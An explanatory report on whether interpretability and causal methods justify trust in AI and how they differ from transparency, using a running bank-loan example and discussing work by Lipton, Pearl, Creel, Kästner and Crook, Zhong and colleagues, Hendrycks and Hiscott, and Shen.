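# Causal and interpretability methods as grounds for trust in AI, and how they differ from transparency

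## What trust, transparency, interpretability and causal explanation mean

Interpretability methods help people understand how an AI model works. Causal methods are ways to find out what would change if part of the model, or some fact about the world around it, were different. Researchers, companies and lawmakers often present both as reasons to trust AI systems, and often add that an explained system is transparent. How far these claims are true depends a good deal on what their terms mean, and people use those terms for quite different things.

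An imaginary bank decides on small loans with a computer model that uses one rule. It approves applicants whose yearly income is 30,000 or more and refuses the rest. Stating this rule gives a *mechanistic explanation* of the model, an account of the internal parts and steps that produce its outputs. Someone who had never seen the rule could still use *behavioural testing*, which means judging a system by its outputs on chosen inputs, without looking inside. They could enter a few hundred made-up applicants and record the model's decisions.

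### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude and trustworthiness is a property, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and either can occur without the other. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) finds that philosophers and psychologists agree on this distinction. A loan officer who signs whatever a model recommends trusts it, whether or not it deserves her trust. Research reviewed in *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) suggests that her expertise and personality also affect how much she trusts it, though neither affects which borrowers repay. In the Holberg Prize interview *What ought we do?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill ranks trustworthiness above trust for a similar reason. She says that trust is only the response, and that the hard part is aligning it with what deserves it.

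Trust also requires something at stake. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) defines trust relative to a "contract", which is something particular that a person expects of the model. She trusts the model to keep the contract if she believes it can and accepts being vulnerable to its actions. The loan officer risks a default, while the applicant risks a refusal he does not deserve. Their contracts differ, so a model can keep the officer's and break the applicant's. We therefore have to specify what a model is trusted to do, and under which conditions, before we can say whether it can be trusted.

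In this report, *trustworthiness* means that a system will do what people rely on it to do, under the conditions in which they rely on it. A system can have that property without any goodwill, so it matters little here that some philosophers would say nobody can really trust software. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* treats reliance and interpersonal trust as separate topics, and *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) acknowledges that benevolence and integrity, two standard ingredients of trust between people, fit software badly.

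Jacovi and Miller give a causal account of what makes trust justified. Suppose the officer trusts the loan software because its screen looks good. Her trust may well turn out fine, since expensive projects tend to have both good screens and good models. But she would trust the software just as much if someone secretly made the model worse, so Jacovi and Miller call such trust unwarranted. They propose testing for this by measuring people's trust, making the model worse or better, and measuring their trust again.

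Other authors define these terms differently. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) counts trust as justified when the person's behaviour is appropriate given how trustworthy the system is. From here on, *justified trust* means trust based on good evidence that the system is trustworthy. A loan officer who checks the model against a thousand fairly sampled past loans has such evidence. Her sample could still be unrepresentative by chance, so justified trust can be misplaced.

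A yes-or-no attitude to trust is often too coarse. A different loan model might judge 80% of salaried applicants correctly but only 20% of self-employed ones. With equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy would be 50%, no better than a coin toss. An officer who knows the pattern can still use the model by following its recommendations for salaried applicants and doing the opposite for self-employed ones. *Calibrated trust* rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the case at hand. The notion goes back to Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of how people come to rely on machines too complex to understand completely.

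On Jacovi and Miller's account, evidence that a model is trustworthy can come from its reasoning or its behaviour. Evidence from reasoning only helps a person who understands the model's true process and has some idea of what a good process would look like, so a layperson may gain nothing from a perfectly clear model of an expert task. Relying on evidence from behaviour means trusting the tests, which are a good guide only if future applicants resemble past ones. If the bank tested its model in a boom and uses it in a recession, it faces a *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and the cases it is used on. It is disputed whether evidence from behaviour can be enough for trust without any explanation.

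### Three things that people call transparency

Suppose the bank now announces that its lending model is transparent. It might mean that it has published the code, the training data, the error rates, or just the fact that a model makes the decisions. This is *disclosure*, and it is what much of the policy discussion means by transparency. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) cites a Stanford index that scores developers of large AI models on 100 indicators of openness, and reports that the average score fell by 17 points from 2024 to 2025. Many companies do not share the size of their models.

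Or the bank might mean that a person can follow the model's whole logic. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, called this *simulatability*. It is a demanding standard, because a person must be able to take the inputs and the model and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. The income rule meets it easily. Lipton also described two weaker standards. *Decomposability* requires each part of the model to have an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure, for instance whether anyone can prove that it settles on a single solution.

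Third, the bank may mean that applicants can tell what the model does and what it will do with their own case. They might learn this from a published table, or from hearing which of their neighbours got a loan, without knowing how the model works inside. *Before the Clinic* (2025), which proposes design principles for medical AI, includes under "transparent design" a clinician's ability to anticipate a model's results without deep knowledge of its internals. This report uses *behavioural transparency* to mean that the people concerned can see what a system does and predict what it will do in new cases.

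These concepts are easily confused. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) equates transparency with disclosure of technical properties, but includes Lipton's three standards in the same definition. Publishing a model's properties doesn't necessarily let a user follow its steps. A bank could publish ten million numbers from its model without helping any applicant understand it. The meaning of "simulatability" has also shifted. Lipton uses it for working through the calculation, while Jacovi and Miller use it for a user's ability to predict the output in a given case, which someone might do without working through the calculation.

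Careful authors also define these terms differently. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey chapter, Mittelstadt uses *interpretability* for questions about how a system functions or how it produced some output. He uses *transparency* for how the people and institutions around the system designed, tested and govern it. The glossary in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines a transparent model as one whose internal logic is fully visible and comprehensible, which is close to what Mittelstadt calls interpretability. A bank that publishes a thorough audit of a model nobody can understand does well by Mittelstadt's definition of transparency, but the model fails the glossary's. If the bank instead used a one-line rule and kept it secret, the rule would meet the glossary's definition, at least for the bank's own engineers,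 but the bank would do poorly by Mittelstadt's.

Physicists have another convention. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define interpretability as structural transparency and reserve *explainability* for the further step of connecting a model's parts to existing scientific knowledge.

None of these usages is wrong. Mittelstadt warns that his may contradict other work, and Afroogh and colleagues call theirs provisional. But an argument that changes the meaning of "transparent" partway through proves nothing, so this report uses three separate terms from here on: disclosure, behavioural transparency, and *readable* model, which means a model whose whole logic a person can follow.

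### Readable models and opaque ones

Most of the models that people worry about are *neural networks*, which pass numbers through a series of layers. A loan network might take in income, debts and payment history. Each unit in the first layer multiplies these by its own *weights*, adds the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces the decision. The weights are set during training and then stay fixed, while the intermediate numbers, or *activations*, are calculated afresh for each applicant. Anyone with access can print all of these numbers, but when there are millions of weights, nobody can read a rule from them.

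One response is to build a readable model from the start. Lipton reports that the American credit-scoring company FICO chose logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, partly because people can interpret it. He also doubts that any type of model is inherently readable. A very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a small neural network, which is presumably why *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of the trees it counts as readable. A weight that looks meaningful may also depend on which other variables are in the model. In Lipton's example, vaccination can appear to go with higher or lower flu risk depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

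The other response is to keep the opaque model, which people cannot read directly, and produce a *post-hoc explanation*, one made after the fact. Often this is a second, simpler model that approximates the first. Mittelstadt finds it confusing to call the approximation an explanation and prefers to treat it as a tool for deriving explanatory statements. A post-hoc explanation has to be *faithful*, meaning that it matches what the original model computes. Afroogh and colleagues argue that if the simpler model were completely faithful, the original would have been readable in the first place, so any post-hoc explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

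This seems right about attempts to replace an entire model with a simpler one, but too hasty about explanations of single decisions. "The network refused this applicant because of his two late payments" can be true even if the rest of the network remains obscure, and Mittelstadt accepts partial explanations of this kind.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Saying that a model refused someone "because" of a feature is a causal claim, and a correlation between that feature and refusals is not enough to support it. The original bank's model uses only income, but the bank's records show that it refuses 60% of applicants from district A and 20% of those from district B. A journalist who concludes from these records that the model penalises district A is mistaken, since an applicant from A who wrote B on the form would get the same decision. District is correlated with refusal only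 because people who earn less tend to live in A.

A *structural causal model* makes this precise. It is a set of equations, one for each variable, saying how its value comes from its direct causes plus background factors. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) gives the general form as V = f(PA, U), with PA for the direct causes ("parents") of V and U for the background. For the bank:

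- Income = f₁(U₁), where U₁ covers job, hours, luck and so on.
- District = f₂(Income, U₂), because what people earn affects where they can afford to live.
- Refusal = 1 if Income is below 30,000, and 0 otherwise.

An *intervention* sets a variable to a value by force. In the equations, this means deleting the line for that variable, putting a constant in its place and leaving the other lines alone. Setting District to B has no effect on Refusal, because District does not appear in the last line. (The intervention here is on what the form says. If actually moving to B led to better-paid work, income would depend on district too, and the bank would need different equations.)

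In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels and holds that information from one level alone cannot answer questions at a higher level.

*Association* describes which things occur together. Pearl writes P(y | x) for the probability of y among cases where one observes x. Here, P(refusal | A) = 0.6 and P(refusal | B) = 0.2.

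*Intervention* concerns what happens if someone acts, and is written P(y | do(x)). If income is the only variable that affects both district and refusal, Pearl's formula gives this probability by averaging the refusal rate at each income within the district over the incomes of *all* applicants. If half the applicants come from each district, 40% of all applicants earn under 30,000. The model refuses all of these and nobody else, so P(refusal | do(A)) = 1 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.4. The sum for do(B) is identical, so the gap of 40 percentage points disappears. This result assumes that no other variable affects both district and refusal. The data cannot confirm that assumption, as Pearl stresses about his own version of the example.

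The journalist would be right about a second bank that ignored income and drew lots, refusing 60% of forms marked A and 20% of forms marked B.

| | Bank that reads income | Bank that draws lots by district |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals among applicants from A | 60% | 60% |
| Refusals among applicants from B | 20% | 20% |
| Refusals if every form said A | 40% | 60% |
| Refusals if every form said B | 40% | 20% |

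Changing the forms immediately distinguishes the two banks, which no number of records of districts and decisions can do. The example also shows that an explanation can match many of a model's decisions and still be false. The explanation "It refuses people from A and approves people from B" agrees with the income model on 70% of applicants, but it doesn't describe anything the model computes.

*Counterfactuals* are statements of what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. A woman from A whom the income bank refused, on an income of 24,000, would have got the loan had she earned 32,000, but not had her form said B. Both answers follow from the bank's equations. At the bank that draws lots, experiments show that writing B on forms cuts refusals from 60% to 20%, but not whether it would have got her the loan. If the bank draws one number between 0 and 1 for each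 applicant, and refuses below 0.6 for A and below 0.2 for B, she must have drawn a number below 0.6. Two thirds of that range lies above 0.2, so her chance of approval with B on her form would have been two in three. If the bank instead makes a separate draw for each district, her chance would have been four in five. Both procedures give the same results in every experiment on new applicants, so telling them apart requires knowing the equations.

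The three levels also apply inside a neural network. Each layer's activations are a function of the previous layer's, so the network is a chain of equations, and a researcher can overwrite an activation much as an applicant can change a form. (This is the basis for *causal abstraction*, in which a simple causal model correctly predicts the effects of such changes on a more detailed one.) *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses a language model that declines harmful requests. It argues that if certain activations predict when the model will decline, this shows only that they contain information about the refusal. If overwriting them changes how often the model declines, they affect the behaviour under the conditions tested, though they need not be *the* mechanism, and the effect may not hold for new kinds of attack. Joshi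 and colleagues complain that researchers often describe evidence from a lower level as if it came from a higher one. They also require *identifiability*, which means that the evidence should single out one explanation, as the journalist's evidence did not.

A one-line rule makes all of this possible for anyone who can see it. The bank can check whether the rule does its job, and an applicant who knows her income can predict the decision. With a network of millions of weights, two questions remain open. The first is whether interpretability and causal methods give good grounds for trusting that the system will do what people rely on it to do. The second is whether an explanation of its mechanism would let the people concerned see what it does and predict what it will do next.

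## Whether explaining a mechanism makes behaviour transparent

The bank's income rule both explains the bank's decisions and lets people predict them. A system's behaviour follows from its parts and how they interact, but knowing the mechanism may not always be enough to derive the behaviour. If it were, a good mechanistic explanation would also make behaviour transparent, and there would be little point in having separate terms for the two.

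### The case for treating them as one

Kästner and Crook (2024) develop this argument in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to work out by experiment what the parts of a trained network do and how they work together. They think that safety depends on it, because a system in use will meet inputs that nobody tried beforehand, and there are usually far too many possible inputs to test them all. Explanations of single decisions do not solve this problem, because people who know which features mattered for one image still know little about the next. Kästner and Crook argue that the network's *functional organisation*, meaning what its parts do and how they combine to produce the behaviour, is what carries over to new cases. People who want to anticipate failures therefore have to understand the system as a whole.

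Kästner and Crook use the example of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet. Researchers found that sticking a written label such as "phone" on an apple made CLIP classify the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook argue that ordinary reliability tests could not have predicted this, and that identifying the label as the decisive part of the image would not explain why CLIP relied on it instead of the fruit. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond to both images and text. Anyone who knows about these neurons can guess that CLIP will classify a mug labelled "piano" as a piano. Kästner and Crook ask what a similar weakness would mean in a system that scans for weapons at an airport.

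It is a good example, though a tester who happened to think of labels could have found the same failure without looking inside the model. The explanation gives testers a reason to try labels and to expect the same problem with objects other than apples.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define mechanistic explanation more exactly in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Such an explanation must concern the network itself, not the product built around it, and must refer to things really present in the network rather than to convenient fictions. It must also give an unbroken causal chain from input to output and be falsifiable.

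They also set a stricter standard of faithfulness than getting the outputs right. Suppose a network M passes its input through several layers, and an explanation E describes a step for each layer. Let xᵢ be the activations of M at layer i, and sᵢ the values that E gives for that layer. E is *explanatorily faithful* over a distribution of inputs D to the extent that sᵢ closely matches xᵢ at every layer. An explanation with the right outputs but the wrong steps has only *behavioural faithfulness*.

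If E meets the stricter standard, someone who can work through E will also arrive at roughly M's output, at least for inputs from D. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to expect an E that a person can work through. They start from the fact that many networks generalise, which means they do well on cases they never saw in training. A network can only do this by picking up regularities in its training data, and regularities allow a description to be shorter than the thing it describes. A record of a pendulum's position over an hour could fill a notebook, but an equation and the starting conditions are enough to reproduce it. So a network that generalises has some structure for an explanation to capture.

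This gives them a short description, but not necessarily one that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is also short, though people can't read it. They therefore add a conjecture, the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of such a network, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it. Both forms apply only to a class of complexity that Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. The conjecture would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which humans could not understand however well they were explained.

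Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument that the conjecture is true, but they do argue that explaining networks to people cannot succeed unless at least its weak form holds. For large networks, then, the claim that whoever knows the mechanism can derive the behaviour depends on the open question of whether a person could know the mechanism.

### Each without the other

Anyone with a large network's published weights and enough computing power can calculate its output for any input and change any part of it to see what happens. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a physicist who knows every particle in the universe and can move each atom at will, but they write that researchers still do not understand the network. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2016) criticise equating the ability to see a system with the ability to know how it works and govern it.

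One could object that weights are only the raw material for an explanation. That seems right, but it weakens the original argument, which was that behaviour follows from the mechanism. Behaviour also follows from the weights, so if the weights are not enough, transparency depends on whether a person can derive the behaviour.

A rule can also be short enough to fit on a postcard and still leave its results obscure. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life runs on a grid of cells, each either live or dead. At every step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. That is the entire mechanism. Now start with a single row of live cells:

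- Three in a row flip between horizontal and vertical forever.
- Four settle within two steps into a fixed shape of six cells.
- Five turn into four separate rows of three, each flipping forever.
- Six grow, split in two and die out completely at the twelfth step.

Hardly anyone could guess this from the rule without running it. For some patterns, even running it doesn't help, because Life can imitate any computer program, so no procedure can determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. Creel makes the general point in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that some outputs cannot be predicted without completing the computation, and others cannot be predicted at all.

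Running a model is, in a sense, a way of predicting its behaviour. If an applicant can run a copy of the bank's model on her own details tonight, she knows tomorrow's decision, which surely makes the model's behaviour more transparent to her. But she learns about only one case. A regulator who wants to know whether the model ever refuses people for a bad reason needs to know about a whole class of cases, including many that nobody has run.

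When a mechanism involves chance, explaining it fully may also leave individual outcomes unpredictable. The bank that draws lots by district could publish its entire procedure, and an applicant from district A would still know only that she has a 60% chance of refusal. Language models are often similar. The network calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it may then pick one at random. A perfect explanation of the network would account for the probabilities but not for which piece was picked.

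Behavioural transparency without a known mechanism is easier to achieve. Suppose the bank switches to an opaque network that takes in the answers to three yes-or-no questions. There are only eight possible sets of answers, so the bank can publish a table of all eight decisions. Anyone can then predict every decision, even though nobody knows how the network works. But thirty such questions would need a table with over a billion rows, and a complete table would be infeasible for a model that takes photographs as input.

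People also predict successfully from incomplete charts of behaviour. Creel cites a model of American presidential elections that Ray Fair published in 1978, on which the party in power wins re-election if the economy is strong. The correlation is fairly robust, so one can forecast with it, but critics do not accept it as a satisfying theory until someone explains the process behind it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly compare an unexplained model to an oracle, which people have reason to believe only because of outside evidence such as its past record. (Whether such a record is enough for justified trust is a separate dispute.)

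### A faithful explanation that does not help the applicant

Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, deliberately separate interpretability from transparency. They consider organisations, such as lenders, that have to give reasons for refusals but want to keep their models secret. They call a model interpretable if people can get a faithful explanation of each decision, and transparent if outsiders can work out the whole model, which they want to prevent.

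Their models consist of rules, and each rule is a set of conditions. The lender refuses an applicant who meets all the conditions of at least one rule. Let C be the set of all conditions the lender might mention, and let fᵣ ⊆ C be the conditions of a rule that applicant q meets. An explanation e ⊆ C is *faithful* for q if fᵣ ⊆ e. The explanation must include every condition of some rule that applies to the applicant, and it may include others. In their method, the extra conditions are also true of her.

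In their example, a rule refuses anyone with an income under 5K. The lender tells a 19-year-old applicant who earns 4K that it refused her for "income under 5K and age at most 20". fᵣ contains one condition and e contains that condition plus another, so the explanation is faithful by their definition. It is also reliable in one respect, because the lender does refuse everyone who meets both conditions. Adding a condition only shrinks the group, so it can't bring in anyone the rule would accept.

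Suppose she waits two years and applies again on the same income. The lender refuses her again, because the rule does not mention age. In the notation of the previous section, P(refusal | do(age = 21)) = 1 for an applicant on 4K, the same as at age 19. She had good reason to expect a different result, because people who hear two conditions joined by "and" normally assume that both made a difference.

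Zhong and colleagues have a reply. The rule "income under 5K" is equivalent to a pair of rules:

- income under 5K and age at most 20
- income under 5K and age over 20

The lender could have written its model this way, and it would then be giving the applicant the rule that led to her refusal. They add that the explanation would come with a notice that there may be other reasons.

This works as a defence of their definition. The two versions refuse exactly the same people, so nobody could tell from decisions alone which one the lender runs. But it doesn't help the applicant. If the lender runs the two-rule version, turning 21 takes her out of one rule and into the other, and she still gets no loan. Even Ayonrinde and Jaburi's stricter standard would not protect her, because the explanation matches the steps the model takes. The notice should stop her from concluding that she will get the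 loan once she no longer meets the stated conditions, but she can't learn from it that only one of them is worth working on.

Their definition is also looser than the standard in their introduction, where they ask that explanations reveal the reasoning process actually used. In the one-rule version, that process doesn't include age. In this report's sense, the explanation is therefore faithful about income and unfaithful about age.

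Zhong and colleagues pick the extra conditions so that the explanation covers as few people in the lender's data as possible, within a limit on its length. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 past applicants earned under 5K, and 30 of those were at most 20 years old. Someone who knows the true rule can identify 200 refusals, but only 30 if they know just the padded explanation. Zhong and colleagues write that explanations would ideally reveal little more than giving none. So a lender can keep every explanation faithful, in their sense, while making its model's behaviour much harder to predict.

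### What each kind of transparency lets a person predict

Lipton and Creel each divide transparency into three kinds, but in different ways. Lipton's standards, described earlier, concern the whole model (simulatability), its parts (decomposability) and its training procedure (algorithmic transparency). Creel's kinds concern different levels of a computer program. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of which algorithm the whole program carries out. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, including the machine and data used. She argues that each can occur without the others.

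Neither author set out to classify kinds of prediction, so the entries below are inferences from their definitions.

| Kind | What it lets a person predict | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | The output for any one input, by doing the calculation | Patterns across many inputs, if the model is large |
| Decomposability | In simple additive models, which way the output moves when one input changes | Effects that depend on several parts acting together |
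| Algorithmic transparency | Whether training will settle on a single solution | What the trained model will decide |
| Functional transparency | Outputs for whole classes of inputs, if the algorithm is simple enough to reason about | Errors in the code, the machine or the data |
| Structural transparency | What changing a part of the code would do | Results that only a run can settle |
| Run transparency | Whether a fault will recur on the same machine with the same data | Other runs |

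A model's simulatability depends on whether one measures its size or the work needed for a single case. Lipton notes that the size can grow much faster than the work. A decision tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions in a row can have over a million endpoints, so a clerk can easily follow it for one applicant without being able to survey the whole tree.

Creel raises a related objection to Lipton's definition. Following one path from an input to an output does not make the whole model transparent, because that path might be unusually simple, as when an input immediately produces an error message. Nobody can follow every path, because there are infinitely many possible inputs. She concludes that a person needs an account of how the parts relate to one another and how they would treat inputs. This seems right for anyone who wants to predict the model's behaviour in general, but an applicant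 who cares only about the decision on her own loan can make do with the path that produced it.

Decomposability can be useful when the parts mean what they seem to mean. Lipton describes a model, reported by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they had asthma. Asthmatic patients in the data had died less often because they received more aggressive treatment. A doctor who can see that asthma lowers the predicted risk can predict how the model will rate her next asthmatic patient, and can see that nobody should use it to decide whom to treat first. Here a readable part makes the model's behaviour more transparent and gives a good reason to distrust it.

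Algorithmic transparency gives little help with particular decisions. Proof that training settles on a unique solution may reassure a bank that retrains its model every month, but it is no help to an applicant. (The label has also drifted. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* adopts Lipton's three terms but uses this one for models whose calculation from input to output is open to scrutiny.)

A less obvious weakness of functional transparency is that it lets people predict what a program *should* do, which can differ from what it does. Creel describes how cosmologists ran the same model on two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors that their community had not known about. Someone who knew the algorithm perfectly would have predicted the correct number, but the program would have produced a different one. Hardware can also cause errors, as when cosmic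 rays flip bits in telescopes carried by balloons, and studying the algorithm or the code would not show which of the resulting data are corrupt.

Creel thinks that someone with a neural network's weights and an image could trace the response of thousands of neurons through to the final classification. In all but the smallest networks, however, it would be difficult to predict the outcome without tracing each step. In this respect, an ordinary image classifier is similar to the Game of Life.

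### Whether a large network fits into a usable explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think the search for such explanations is mostly a mistake. The weights of today's advanced models take up terabytes. An explanation that a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is about a billion times smaller than the model. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they reason, it should be possible to build a far simpler model that does the same job. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

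They also argue that a short explanation keeps the general pattern but drops the exceptions. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle exceptions, and failures on them are often the dangerous ones.

This is a convincing argument against the idea that a short explanation could cover everything a large model does. But Kästner and Crook anticipated the worry about complexity, and they do not think anyone needs to explain a model down to its parameters. Researchers look for patterns, and one pattern can involve many parameters and recur many times in the same network. Kästner and Crook's best evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which Chris Olah and colleagues found a group of neurons that detects curves.

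The researchers generated the images that most strongly activate each neuron, sorted the neurons of the first five layers into families, and traced the curve detectors' connections back to the input. They also showed the detectors artificial curves with different fills and colours, which ruled out the explanation that these neurons respond only to certain curved objects. One of the researchers then used what they had learned to set the weights of a curve-detecting network by hand, and it responded to the same images much as the original did. The original circuit has around 50,000 parameters, but the researchers say that a few sentences can describe its algorithm. Early filters combine into lines and rough curves, which then combine into curves.

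The hand-built copy is strong evidence for the explanation, since a vague or mistaken one would probably not have produced a copy that works. But detecting curves is a small part of classifying images. Someone who knows this circuit can predict how its neurons will respond to a new curve, but not whether the classifier will mistake a bus for an ambulance. Kästner and Crook say that safety requires understanding the *whole* system, but their main example explains only a small part of one.

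Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers worked intensively for months on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and found a group of neurons that seemed to handle a specific task. When the researchers slightly changed the task's format, the neurons did it less well. Anyone who relied on those neurons to explain the model would have made wrong predictions when the question was rephrased.

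Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the charge that the field is reductionist. Life scientists study mechanisms in organs, in cells and between molecules, and no one level is the properly mechanistic one. By the same reasoning, a meteorologist can give a mechanistic account of a storm without mentioning molecules. This responds to the part of the objection that says researchers should not try to understand AI by tracing neurons, because meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracing molecules.

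Some of this disagreement is only about terminology. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour *representation engineering*, a method for finding meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons. They present it as the alternative to mechanistic interpretability, while Kästner and Crook count it as an example of mechanistic interpretability.

A higher-level explanation is still a compression, so it can still miss edge cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi more or less grant this. They endorse the saying that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that guarantees about a safety-critical system may need much more precision than monitoring or steering it does. But Hendrycks and Hiscott go too far if they mean that short explanations *always* miss the exceptions, because the one-sentence account of CLIP's neurons predicts a strange failure.

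A short explanation doesn't show where it stops being true. To find out, someone has to test the system on unusual cases. Williams and colleagues also recommend studying edge cases and breakdowns carefully, but because they think this is a good source of evidence about mechanisms.

### When an explanation does allow prediction

A mechanistic explanation can make behaviour transparent only within its scope. It is faithful over some distribution of inputs, and a distribution shift can take the system outside that range. Its scope also depends on how much of the system it covers. People usually deal with a system that may call other software, combine several models or make repeated passes over a problem, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect explanations of the network alone to be insufficient for many such systems. They compare groups of interacting AI agents to a flock of birds, which one may not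 understand by studying each bird. Kästner and Crook likewise accept that mechanistic knowledge will not let people precisely predict all the effects of using a model in the real world, though they expect it to do better than explanations of single decisions.

Within its scope, the explanation must also be complete enough for what someone wants to predict. The 19-year-old can use her padded explanation to predict that the lender will refuse her equally young and equally poor neighbour, but not to work out what would get her the loan. For that, she needs to know every rule that disqualifies her, without any conditions that make no difference. If she has no job and another rule refuses the unemployed, even a full and unpadded statement of the income rule would mislead her about what she has to change.

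Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that transparency can refer either to properties of AI systems or to people's epistemic situation. Behavioural transparency is of the second kind, so the same explanation can provide it for one person and not for another. In Creel's example of a diagnostic system, a step-by-step account of the computation would help the engineers who maintain the system but be useless to doctors. Doctors would get more use from a list of the three or four symptoms that mattered most, even though the system never computes such a list.

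A person can understand an explanation without being able to use it. An applicant may understand the income rule and still be unable to predict her own result, because she doesn't know whether the bank counts overtime. A person may also be able to understand each step of a long computation but not live long enough to check them all, as Creel notes of some computer-aided proofs.

The income rule meets these conditions for nearly everyone, so it makes explanation and prediction look like the same thing. The explanation of the curve circuit meets them for specialists, and for one small part of what the classifier does. Kästner and Crook suggest that such expert knowledge can matter to other people too, because laypeople often trust a technology in the belief that someone understands it deeply. That belief may be correct, and may even be a good reason for trust, but laypeople still have to rely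 on the expert to predict what the technology will do.

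## Whether justified trust needs an account of the mechanism

Laypeople may trust a technology because they believe an expert understands it, but sometimes no expert does. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. They had good reason to trust it because they had seen it work in many patients. An AI system might earn trust in the same way, through a record of good behaviour, even if nobody can explain that behaviour.

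### Shen's argument

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that trust can be justified without an account of the mechanism. He treats an AI system as a tool, a function that turns input data into output data. He counts any random numbers the system uses as part of the input, so the same input always gives the same output. A tool has no intentions, so trust in it can only concern what it will do.

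Like Jacovi and Miller, Shen holds that people trust a system to fulfil a particular contract. He gives a contract three parts:

- D, the distribution of inputs on which someone will rely on the system
- T, a set of tasks, each of which measures some property of the system's behaviour on those inputs
- S, a rule that turns the measurements into 1 for success or 0 for failure

For the bank, D might be next year's applicants, T might measure the share of approved borrowers who default, and S might give 1 if that share is below 3%. Leaving off Shen's subscripts, the degree to which someone should trust a model f with this contract is

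P( S(f, T, D) = 1 | B )

This is the probability that the model will succeed, given the evidence B about its behaviour. Shen calls it a trustworthiness score, but in this report's terms it measures how much trust the evidence justifies. B consists of *behaviour certificates*, each of which pairs a piece of evidence with a conclusion about behaviour. The evidence can be a test result or a mathematical proof. For example, if a network's design makes it ignore the order of its inputs, one can prove that shuffling them won't change its output.

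Interpretability can also supply certificates, meaning evidence about how a model will behave. For example, researchers found that an image model was using spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, so it will probably miss the sauce in images without a spoon. But on Shen's account, facts about the mechanism matter to trust only for what they imply about behaviour.

He then sets out a ladder of access to a model.

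| Level | Access | Questions a person can answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not know that the model exists | None |
| 1 | Knows of the model but can run it only to a limited extent | What its inputs and outputs look like |
| 2 | Can run it at will but cannot see inside | How it performs on any task and data |
| 3 | Can run it at will and understand its inside | What it has learned and how it reaches decisions |

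The rest of the argument is that evaluating a contract requires being able to run the model on whatever tasks and data seem relevant. Level 2 provides this, so it is sufficient. Level 3 adds only an understanding of how the model works internally, so interpretability is not necessary.

Shen argues that interpretability is not sufficient for trust either, using the case of someone who can read a model but not run it. Programmers who can read every line of a complex program still test it, and medicine relies on randomised trials even when a drug has a plausible mechanism. He concludes that being able to run the model is necessary as well as sufficient.

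"Necessary" is too strong as a general claim, because anyone who reads the bank's income rule knows what it will do without running it. Shen more or less accepts this, since he allows that internal knowledge can be enough for simple models and limits the claim to "many real problems".

The claim of sufficiency is harder to assess. People who can run a model on any input they choose still can't run it on every input, and they may not know which of its outputs are right. The bank cannot test its model on next year's applicants until they apply, and may not learn for years whether they repay. Shen acknowledges that the right data may be missing, that people then have to infer how the model will behave from other evidence, and that this can take enormous effort. His argument shows that level 2 lets people collect the right kind of evidence, but not that they will be able to collect enough of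 it.

He also concedes that interpretability has benefits. It can need much less data. Someone who sees that a loan model deducts points for every change of address can predict problems for nurses who move between hospitals, without having any nurses' records. It also helps when people can't fully specify the contract. A person may look at how a model works, conclude that it is unfair, and only later identify the definition of fairness that it violates. Shen thinks interpretability is especially good at revealing limitations, because one clear flaw in a model's reasoning shows that it will fail on a class of inputs, while dozens of sensible-looking steps do not establish that it will succeed.

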